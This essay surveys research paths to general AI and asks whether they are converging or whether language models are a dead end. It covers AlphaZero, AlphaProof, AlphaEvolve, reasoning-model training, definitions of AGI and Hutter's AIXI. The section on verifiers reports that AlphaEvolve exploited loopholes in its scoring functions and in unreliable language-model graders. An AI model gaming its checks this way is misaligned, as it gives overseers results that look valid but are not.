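# Are the Research Paths to General AI Converging, or Are Language Models a Dead End?

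## The research paths and the two questions about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can learn and do the full range of cognitive work people can. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s along several paths, often as rivals. Some wrote rules by hand, while others built programs that look ahead through possible moves, trained neural networks on text, or let machines learn by trial and error. Researchers now debate whether these paths are converging and whether large language models, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, are a dead end. Each of these two questions can be read in several ways, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions.

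### The paths

A single task makes the paths easier to compare. Somebody enters an unfamiliar building and wants the shortest route to room 312.

A large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts its way through a very large body of existing text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the token that actually came next more likely. Given a description of the building, the finished model writes out directions one token at a time. Its training text included many descriptions of hospitals and office blocks, so it can make useful guesses, such as that room 312 is probably on the third floor. But pretraining favours plausible text, and plausible directions can be wrong, for example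 by leading through a wall. Developers then train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. After that the weights stay fixed, so a mistake in one visitor's directions doesn't improve the directions given to the next visitor unless the surrounding software keeps notes.

The simplest form of search involves no learning. A program given the floor plan as a list of junctions and corridor lengths can work outward from the entrance, recording the shortest distance to each junction, until no shorter way to room 312 remains. The route it finds is provably the best one. But somebody has to supply the plan, and in most interesting problems the possibilities multiply far too fast to go through. So researchers add learned guesses about which options to examine, or a verifier, a procedure that checks finished candidates. *Shots on Goal*, a survey of twelve proposed paths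 to AGI by the blogger fchaubard, lists as a separate path having a language model generate many answers and then checking them. This suits problems where checking an answer is easier than producing one. It is easy to check that a route reaches room 312, but hard to check that no shorter route exists unless you have the plan.

A program synthesis system learns a program, sometimes from only a handful of worked examples. Suppose the system gets three other floor plans with the shortest routes marked. It assembles short programs from basic steps ("list the neighbouring junctions", "mark this one as visited", "repeat"), discards those that fail on the three examples, and runs one of the remaining programs on the new building. With luck, that program is the search procedure from the last paragraph. DreamCoder, a 2021 system that fchaubard cites, alternates between solving tasks and adding reusable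 pieces to a library, and retrains a neural network to propose better programs. The number of possible programs is still enormous, and something has to turn the building into symbols before synthesis can start.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the learner's own experience as data. A robot at the entrance wanders about, gets a reward on reaching room 312 and pays a small penalty for every step. One classic method, temporal difference learning, keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each spot s and corrects it after every move:

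V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the spot it led to, γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets the size of the correction. Over many walks, the higher estimates spread backward from room 312 to the entrance, and the robot moves wherever the estimates are highest. The drawback is that this method needs so many attempts. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* on the AI news site Transformer, while a teenager needs perhaps fifty hours. Developers also apply RL to language models, using mathematics and coding problems that a program can grade, and call this RL with verifiable rewards.

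A world model learns, mostly from video, sound and sensor readings, to predict how a situation will change, including after an action. After training on thousands of walks through other buildings, such a system could predict what probably lies beyond the fire door, simulate several routes and choose the best. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, described this kind of planning in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026). His own design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts a compressed summary of the scene instead of its pixels, so it can predict that the corridor continues without predicting the pattern on the carpet. Transformer notes that this kind of planning so far works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

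Symbolic AI starts from knowledge that people write down. An engineer enters facts (corridor B joins the lobby to the east stairs) and rules (if X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, then X leads to Z), and the program derives a route by applying them. Anyone can inspect the steps, but the program can use only what the engineer entered and what follows from it. A neurosymbolic system combines these facts and rules with a neural network, which might read door signs in camera images and add them as facts.

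These descriptions already overlap. Planning with a world model and program synthesis both involve search, the first inside a learned simulator and the second through possible programs.

### From hand-written rules to reasoning models

Neural networks are as old as the field. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple network that learned by adjusting its connections, in the late 1950s. By 1971 hand-coded rules had displaced that approach. Transformer gives the example of a 1970s medical program. Researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and transcribed the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words.

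Neural networks came back around 2010, with more data and faster machines, and the image-recognition system AlexNet showed how well they could work in 2012. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined them with search in 2016, and a year later AlphaZero used a single algorithm to beat specialised programs at several games without any examples of human play. Also in 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that weighs the earlier tokens in a passage against each other when predicting the next. OpenAI scaled it up and turned it into a product. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post, dates the later landmarks to 2022, when training on human feedback produced chatbots, and to 2024, when developers got models to work through a problem at length before answering. These were the first reasoning models, and they used more test-time compute (computation done when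 the model is answering a question).

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, concluded from this history that general methods that take advantage of more computation usually beat attempts to build in human thinking. He called this the Bitter Lesson, and people who want to scale language models often quote it. Sutton's former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, drew a different conclusion and left DeepMind to pursue learning from experience without imitating human data.

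### What "converging" can mean

Sometimes the claim is about engineering, that builders are putting several methods into one system. In GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a language model, RL, symbols and a world model appear together. OpenAI credits advances in pretraining and RL, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when ARC Prize, a benchmark organisation, put the model into game-like environments without instructions, it turned them into compact symbolic world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

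A different claim is that very different methods arrive at the same internal solution. Suppose one network is trained on written directions through the building and another learns by wandering through it. If both end up with essentially the same internal floor plan, they have converged, even though nobody joined them together. By contrast, a language model that calls a separate route planner combines two methods without a shared solution. Evidence for shared solutions has to come from inside the networks, and it is mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small language model, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, came to represent the board internally. It also describes a later experiment in which models predicted New York driving directions almost perfectly while their internal picture of the city contained impossible routes, so good directions are weak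 evidence of a good map. Astra's shorthand is a borderline case because the model came up with the notation itself. It may be better evidence of where a trained language model ends up than of what engineers combined.

Sometimes people use "convergence" to mean that money and researchers are concentrating on one approach. LeCun speaks of hundreds of billions invested in the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, once said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Other approaches also attract money, and LeCun's AMI Labs and Silver's Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, though that is far less than the sums LeCun is complaining about. In this sense, the whole field could converge on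 a mistake, so someone who thinks language models are a dead end can agree that the field is converging on them and object for that reason.

### What "dead end" can mean

The mildest version of the dead-end claim is that more pretraining alone will not reach AGI. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," LeCun said in a 2025 interview that Fortune (2025) quoted. Consistent with this, improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This doesn't prove the claim, since developers may have turned to RL because it was cheaper, and nobody has pushed pretraining alone to its limit. But because developers already rely on more than pretraining, the claim is no objection to systems like Astra, even if it is true.

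Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, makes the bolder claim that language models will fall short even with RL, tools and search added. He compares an LLM to a very dense net whose mesh tightens with more data and parameters but still has holes. He argues that because the architecture and weights are fixed after training, the model can recombine what it has stored but cannot form really new concepts. RL before release doesn't answer this objection, because the weights are frozen afterwards. Cao would nevertheless keep the language model and integrate it with a symbolic procedure.

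Another claim is that no system built around a language model will ever reach general AI. LeCun comes closest to making it. According to Brown University, he considers the LLM approach essentially a dead end, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his advice to researchers, "Don't Work on LLMs". But that advice could rest on the thought that the big companies have the subject covered. Silver's bet is even weaker evidence. He wrote that generative language and the other approaches were in good hands without him, which is hardly a prediction that they will fail. To defend the claim, a critic would have to rule out every hybrid, including those nobody has tried, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that today.

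How much these positions differ depends on how large the missing advance is. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts advances into ordinary incremental research, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the 2024 reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. If one more standard breakthrough is enough, pretraining alone was insufficient, but language models were not a dead end. A paradigm shift might keep the language model as a component or discard it. Astral Codex Ten interprets LeCun as expecting AGI to come from another kind of deep learning, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as expecting it to come from deep learning combined with something else.

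LeCun's sentence about "just" scaling is compatible with a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. If pretraining keeps growing, somebody finds a way to give the models lasting memory, and the result is AGI, both statements will have been true, because existing techniques will have scaled to AGI but only with an added innovation. The two men do disagree, as LeCun's harsher statements make plain, but not in these two sentences, which are the kind that get quoted against each other.

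### The definition of AGI changes the answer

The term "AGI" is even less clearly defined. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that "human-level" doesn't specify an agreed set of tasks, a way to add up abilities, or a particular human to compare with. Companies choose definitions that suit them. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks", Microsoft's "all tasks" and OpenAI's "economically valuable work", and notes that the path to AGI could depend on which definition is used.

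In February 2026 four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that "by reasonable standards" we already have generally intelligent machines (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). On their view, general intelligence requires breadth and real competence, but not perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like mind or a body. Johnson, in their university's account of the essay, mentions their example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. If they are right, every version of the dead-end claim that counts today's models as language models is false, because those models are already generally intelligent.

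In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that "AGI" originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones, and that high scores on known tests don't establish it. They want reliable generalisation and self-directed pursuit of goals, and find that current systems fall short of both. Part of this dispute is factual and may change with newer models, but much of it is about what "AGI" requires, which benchmarks can't settle.

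Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the question measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, split this into ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, and give each 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Those models are old now, but it still matters that both got zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new things. Because the abilities have equal weights, a system that stays at zero there cannot score above 90%, however good it is at everything else. Adopting this definition therefore means accepting that AGI needs something like continual learning, the lasting acquisition of knowledge after training ends. The definition also leaves out motor skills, which removes one reason for preferring world models trained on physical experience.

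OpenAI's Charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into breadth and autonomy. The Charter's definition doesn't specify how the system learns, so a language model with frozen weights and a well-kept file of notes could qualify if it did the work. That would not satisfy Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills.

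When Astra appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether this model met the definition, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived without defining it, and Marcus answered that declaring victory before defining the term only muddies the debate.

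## The case that the methods are merging in working systems

The engineering version of the convergence claim is fairly easy to check by looking at what builders have put into their systems. The best evidence for it is a line of systems that begins with AlphaGo. In each of them, a neural network proposes something (a move, a step in a proof, a program), another procedure checks or scores the proposal, and the system uses the outcome to make better proposals. AlphaGo used search and reinforcement learning. Later systems added language models and formal logic, and by 2024 Google DeepMind was using all four on the same mathematics problems.

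### Networks that learn from their own search

AlphaGo narrowed its search with two networks. A policy network, which learned first from human experts' games and then by RL, picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated who was winning. In March 2016 a version of this program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and used a single network for both tasks, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

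The program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and walks down the tree. At every position it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. The count n is the number of simulations that have taken this move, N is the number that have taken any move from this position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates the new position once and returns a probability for each next move, along with an estimate v of the result. The program then uses v to update Q and n for every move on the path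 to that position.

Suppose c = 1 and the program has run 11 simulations from some position, ten through move A and one through move B.

| Move | Q | P | n | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, after 11 simulations | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.68 |
| B, after 11 simulations | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A, after 12 simulations | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.69 |
| B, after 12 simulations | 0.25 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 |

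Move A has the better average and the network rates it higher, but the program runs the twelfth simulation on B because it has barely explored that move. If that simulation returns a poor value of 0.1, B's average falls to 0.25 and the program goes back to A.

After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, AlphaGo Zero plays a move, favouring those it visited most. The visit counts are usually a better guide than the network's first glance, so the program also uses them as a training target. Write π for the share of visits each move received, p for the network's own probabilities and z for the final result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training then reduces

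(z − v)² − π·log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term falls as the network gets better at forecasting the result, and the term with the logarithm falls as its first glance comes to match the search. The improved network then guides the next round of games. Search supplies the training data, and training makes the search better.

The finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the same network played the move it scored highest and was rated 3,055, roughly the level of the 2015 AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points to an already strong network. That figure understates the contribution of search, because the network had learned to choose moves from the results of earlier searches.

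Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, started from random play and the rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program full of hand-coded chess knowledge, after four hours of training, and it lost no games in a 100-game match between them. It examined about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves. Those four hours required a lot of computing power, though, with 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generating games and another 64 training the network.

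The title calls the algorithm general, but the networks it produced were less general. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well.

### Proofs and programs

Google DeepMind applied this design to mathematics with AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof is built from tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved, so proving a theorem is like playing a one-player game. The position is the list of open goals, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when no goals remain. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs.

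The proposing network began as a fairly ordinary language model. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 3 billion parameters and first learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. After that, it was trained with RL on AlphaZero's pattern, guiding a tree search and learning from the proofs the search found.

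AlphaProof needed a supply of problems because mathematics, unlike a board game, has no single starting position from which a program can play itself forever. People have written relatively few problems in Lean, so another language model, based on Gemini, translated about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. A bad translation did little harm because it was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

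For problems that search did not solve, the team added what it calls test-time RL. The system generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, and repeats the whole learning loop on them, so its weights change in response to a single question. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes on one TPU per problem and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search. With 500 TPU-days of test-time RL, it solved 58.3%. This last gain came from further learning after a lot of search, and it is some of the clearest measured support for combining the two. At the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

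At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at the silver-medal level, one point short of gold. But experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of computing. The main round of training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days.

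Other groups have since built their own provers. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It also describes Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, which combines tree search over Lean proofs with reasoning in ordinary language and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad.

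AlphaEvolve applies the pattern to program synthesis. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores any program automatically. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. Draw a promising program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and ask a language model for changes.
3. Run the changed program and score it.
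4. Store it in the database, where a high score makes it a likely parent for the next round.

The team tried this on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. To find this method, it redesigned large parts of an optimisation program over 15 mutations, according to Google DeepMind (2025). It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

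The cost varies greatly with the problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, usually asking for programs that search for a mathematical object instead of writing it down directly. One slow call to the language model could then start a cheap search through millions of candidates. On one simple problem, they beat the published record using a cheap model and a few dollars in model fees. On a harder one, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Google's own models aren't essential, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version of the loop, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

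AlphaEvolve learns only in a loose sense. The language model's weights don't change from round to round, and all the progress is stored in the database. A run produces a better program for one problem, whereas AlphaZero's training makes the system itself a better player.

Georgiev and his co-authors, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, also chained several systems together. They were looking for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, a Gemini system called Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof turned the proof into checked Lean code. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof was too hard for AlphaProof to translate, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

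### Reasoning models

All of these are specialised systems, and an advocate of convergence needs to show the same loop at work in a general one. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason through RL with verifiable rewards, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) applies the same algorithm to Lean proofs, and the steps are simple enough to follow with numbers:

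1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say eight, each with its working.
2. A program checks every attempt and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt gets about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58.
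4. The training procedure changes the weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the others less likely. Then it moves on to the next problem.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard. *Leanabell-Prover* kept problems that the model had solved in 2 to 16 of 32 tries.

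In this basic form nobody marks the individual steps. An attempt earns credit as a whole, so training strengthens whatever habits tend to come before right answers, such as testing a result or giving up on a bad idea. (Whether it gives the model abilities it lacked or makes existing ones more reliable is a dispute of its own.)

Those habits are why a long chain of thought can be called a search. Asked to factor 391, a model might try 7 and get a remainder of 6, try 13 and get a remainder of 1, then try 17, get exactly 23, and multiply back to check. It has rejected two candidates and verified a third in a single stream of text. François Chollet similarly described OpenAI's o3 as searching through programs written in natural language. Competitors on the ARC puzzles use refinement loops to repeat this cycle of trying and checking from outside the model.

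A chain of thought only partly resembles AlphaGo's search. It keeps no visit counts and has no rule like the one above for dividing its effort. The network that proposes an idea also judges it, often with no outside check until the answer is finished, so it can reason its way into a mistake. Still, more thinking helps, much as more search does. Hubert and colleagues note that with both R1 and OpenAI's o1, performance rose with the logarithm of compute, both in training and when answering, so each doubling produced a roughly similar gain.

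Deep Think and a model from OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, as Georgiev and colleagues record, although Hubert and colleagues, in a paper published that November, still describe the contest as out of reach for language models. Deep Think writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language and did not use Lean. The medals are consistent with convergence, since search may have moved inside the model and taken the merger further than before. They are also consistent with the scaling view that a good enough language model made the extra machinery unnecessary.

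### Hassabis's position

Demis Hassabis has backed this line of work from the beginning, and his is probably the best-known statement of the convergence view. When asked in January 2026 whether language models were reaching their limits, he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that large foundation models will be "the key component of the final AGI systems". Foundation models are large pretrained models, usually language models that also handle images and sound. He was sure they would be a key component and rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He was unsure only whether they would be the sole component.

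He said that, if pushed, he would guess that one or two big breakthroughs are still missing, likely in continual learning, better memory and long-term planning. His later 50% estimate sounds slightly more open to scaling alone, but the wording of two interviews is weak evidence of a change in view. He also described hybrid systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaEvolve as a possible route, and suggested that AlphaZero's way of building on what it already knew might help foundation models keep learning after release. He added that this method worked in games, which are much easier than the real world, and that nobody has yet made it work for foundation models.

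Hassabis sets a very high bar for AGI, requiring every cognitive ability that people have, up to inventing general relativity or a new genre of art, and he would add physical skills. Someone who asks only for competent office work could accept his views on the methods and still conclude that fewer ideas are missing. He is also not a neutral judge of hybrid systems, because his company built the most famous ones.

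### The dependence on a verifier

Every success described so far relied on a quick and fairly trustworthy way to score an attempt. Go has rules that determine the winner, Lean has its proof checker, and AlphaEvolve's users write a scoring function. Most of what people do for a living can't be scored this way. For example, no program can reliably score a business strategy or a history book.

The score also has to take little time and effort to produce. AlphaGo Zero's first run used 4.9 million games, and the rules determined each result almost effortlessly. If an expert had needed an hour to judge each game, the judging would have taken about 2,500 working years. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and put tasks that need experiments by hand outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

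Even in mathematics, a search can earn a high score without solving the problem. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the scoring. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the scoring program tests it only at certain points. A function that dips below zero between those points would still get full marks. A better search is more likely to find such gaps, so as the part of the system that proposes solutions improves, the part that checks them has to become more rigorous.

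Lean's checker is much harder to fool, but it only confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, not that the statement captures what the mathematician meant. Human experts took care of that at the 2024 Olympiad. Hubert and colleagues add that contest problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research also involves inventing new ones and judging which are interesting.

People also supply much of the judgement in AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the system, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. The two reports needn't conflict, because setting up a run is much quicker than discovering what to ask for. A small hint could also make a large difference. In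 one experiment, AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest possible Nikodym set (a relative of the Kakeya set), and its results stayed well short of the best known. The mathematicians then told it what size was achievable, but not how to achieve it. Its results improved immediately and eventually reached that size.

Defenders of the convergence view have two decent replies. The first is that the range of problems with easy-to-check answers keeps growing. AlphaProof's training converted a million problems from ordinary language into statements that a machine could check, which nobody could have done on that scale a few years earlier. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that by 2026 Aristotle and AxiomProver had each written checked Lean solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Harder work still involves people. Two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to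 formalise a single theorem, and a mathematician spent ten days guiding an AI system through a result in mathematical physics. The growth is real but limited to mathematics, and it is hard to see how it would ever extend to something like a history book.

The other reply is that a language model can do the scoring. AlphaEvolve already allows this for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, and developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, as Transformer notes. A model can grade the history book, but it makes mistakes, and a search that runs long enough will find them. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. Such a grader is useful as long as its mistakes are harder to find than good work is. That may well be the case for a short essay but not for a five-year plan,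 and it could change as graders improve. One could test it by training a model against an automatic grader and then asking human experts who had no part in the training whether the work had improved.

### From narrow combinations to a general one

Even if the checking problem were solved, a critic could still object that separate combinations for Go, proofs and programs don't amount to one that works for everything. AlphaZero needed a new network for each game. AlphaProof left geometry to another system, and AlphaEvolve mostly searches for objects with good scores and cannot prove that no better object exists. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at problems that can be solved by finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

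The critic leaves out that these systems have become more general. The 2016 AlphaGo played one game. AlphaZero's algorithm played three with the same settings, AlphaProof's single network could attempt nearly any statement that Lean can express, and users moved AlphaEvolve from number theory to data-centre scheduling by changing the starting program and the scoring function. A reasoning model is broader still, using one set of weights for algebra, code and letters. Much of this breadth comes from language-model pretraining, which AlphaGo and AlphaZero lacked, and that is a good reason to expect language models to remain part of these combined systems.

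The benefits of the loop may not spread as widely as the model's knowledge does. Training on checkable problems might teach habits, such as testing an idea before relying on it, that also help where nobody can check the answer. Transformer credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations, where it is hard to tell which action deserved the reward.

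## The theoretical case that different methods approach the same solution

Two arguments suggest that the merging of language models, search and RL may reflect something about intelligence, and not only that the combination works in practice. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an ideal agent whose definition contains prediction, search and reward, which makes practical methods look like partial versions of that agent. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal representations of trained networks and concludes that they are coming to represent the world in the same way. If either argument is right, the path researchers start on should matter less.

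### One equation for prediction, search and reward

Hutter's agent, AIXI, builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose you have seen the start of a sequence of bits and want to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method uses every computer program whose output begins with those bits. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Shorter programs, which are simpler explanations of the data, therefore get more weight, but every program that fits the data gets some.

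Infinitely many programs reproduce the data, but suppose there were only two, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the short program has 0.8 of the total and the long one 0.2. If the short program outputs a 1 next and the long one a 0, the method gives the 1 a probability of 0.8. If a 0 then appears, the short program no longer matches the data, and the long one gets all the weight.

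AIXI adds actions to this scheme. At step k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this continues until step m, the end of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing aₖ in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum, which is Solomonoff's, runs over every program q that, given the agent's actions, outputs the whole sequence of observations and rewards, including those already received. Looking for programs that fit is program synthesis, and weighting them to forecast what comes next is prediction. Each program is also a world model, since it maps actions to their consequences. The square brackets contain the total future reward, which RL tries to maximise. The alternating max and Σ signs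 describe a search in which AIXI picks the best action at each step and averages over the observations and rewards that could follow. This search resembles the lookahead in game-playing programs, but it extends to the end of the agent's life.

In the room 312 example, AIXI is the visitor and stands in front of two doors. Only the two programs above fit everything it has seen. The 3-bit program puts the room behind the left door, and the 5-bit program puts it behind the right one. AIXI gets 10 points for reaching the room and loses 1 for every door it opens.

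| First action | If the 3-bit program is right (0.8) | If the 5-bit program is right (0.2) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the left door | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Open the right door | 8 | 9 | 8.2 |

The 8s come from looking ahead. After a wrong door only one program still fits, and the best next action is to open the other door. AIXI opens the left door first. (The equation uses the raw weights of 1/8 and 1/32, but this shrinks both averages by the same factor and leaves the choice unchanged.)

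In his 2003 paper, Hutter argues that the same agent can formally solve sequence prediction, strategic games, function minimisation, and reinforcement and supervised learning. In the 2012 paper, he suggests that researchers can regard existing approaches to AI as "effective approximations" of this theory, much as physicists regard older theories as approximations of deeper ones. On this view, a language model would approximate the last sum, and AlphaZero would approximate the search, with the rules of the game supplied. Symbolic AI fits less well because the equation contains no logic, and Hutter expects AIXI to learn logical reasoning if that helps it collect reward.

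An early working example, the program MC-AIXI-CTW, combined a prediction method from data compression with a tree search that had succeeded in computer Go. Hutter reports that the same agent learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. These are small games, but the design resembles what builders later arrived at by starting from practice rather than theory.

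### Prediction as compression

The data-compression method was included because predicting well and compressing well are the same problem, a connection that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. If a predictor gives a symbol probability p, a coder can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. When there are two possible symbols and the predictor gives one of them probability 0.8, that symbol takes 0.32 bits and the other takes 2.32. If the likelier symbol turns up 80% of the time, the average is 0.72 bits, against 1 bit for a predictor that always says fifty-fifty. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that this average is what pretraining minimises. A language model with a lower loss on some text can therefore compress that text losslessly into fewer bits.

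The same paper credits Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, with showing experimentally that language models are general-purpose compressors. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), models that compress better also tend to do better on other tasks. Hutter had assumed such a connection years earlier when he set up a prize for compressing part of Wikipedia, on the theory that a program needs something like understanding to find the regularities in human knowledge.

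Pretraining pushes a network toward Solomonoff induction, but it is unclear how close the network gets. These experiments usually count only the size of the compressed text, not the size of the trained model. Solomonoff induction weights each program by its whole length, which here would include the network. A model with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up about 6 gigabytes, so it counts as a short description only if the dataset is enormous.

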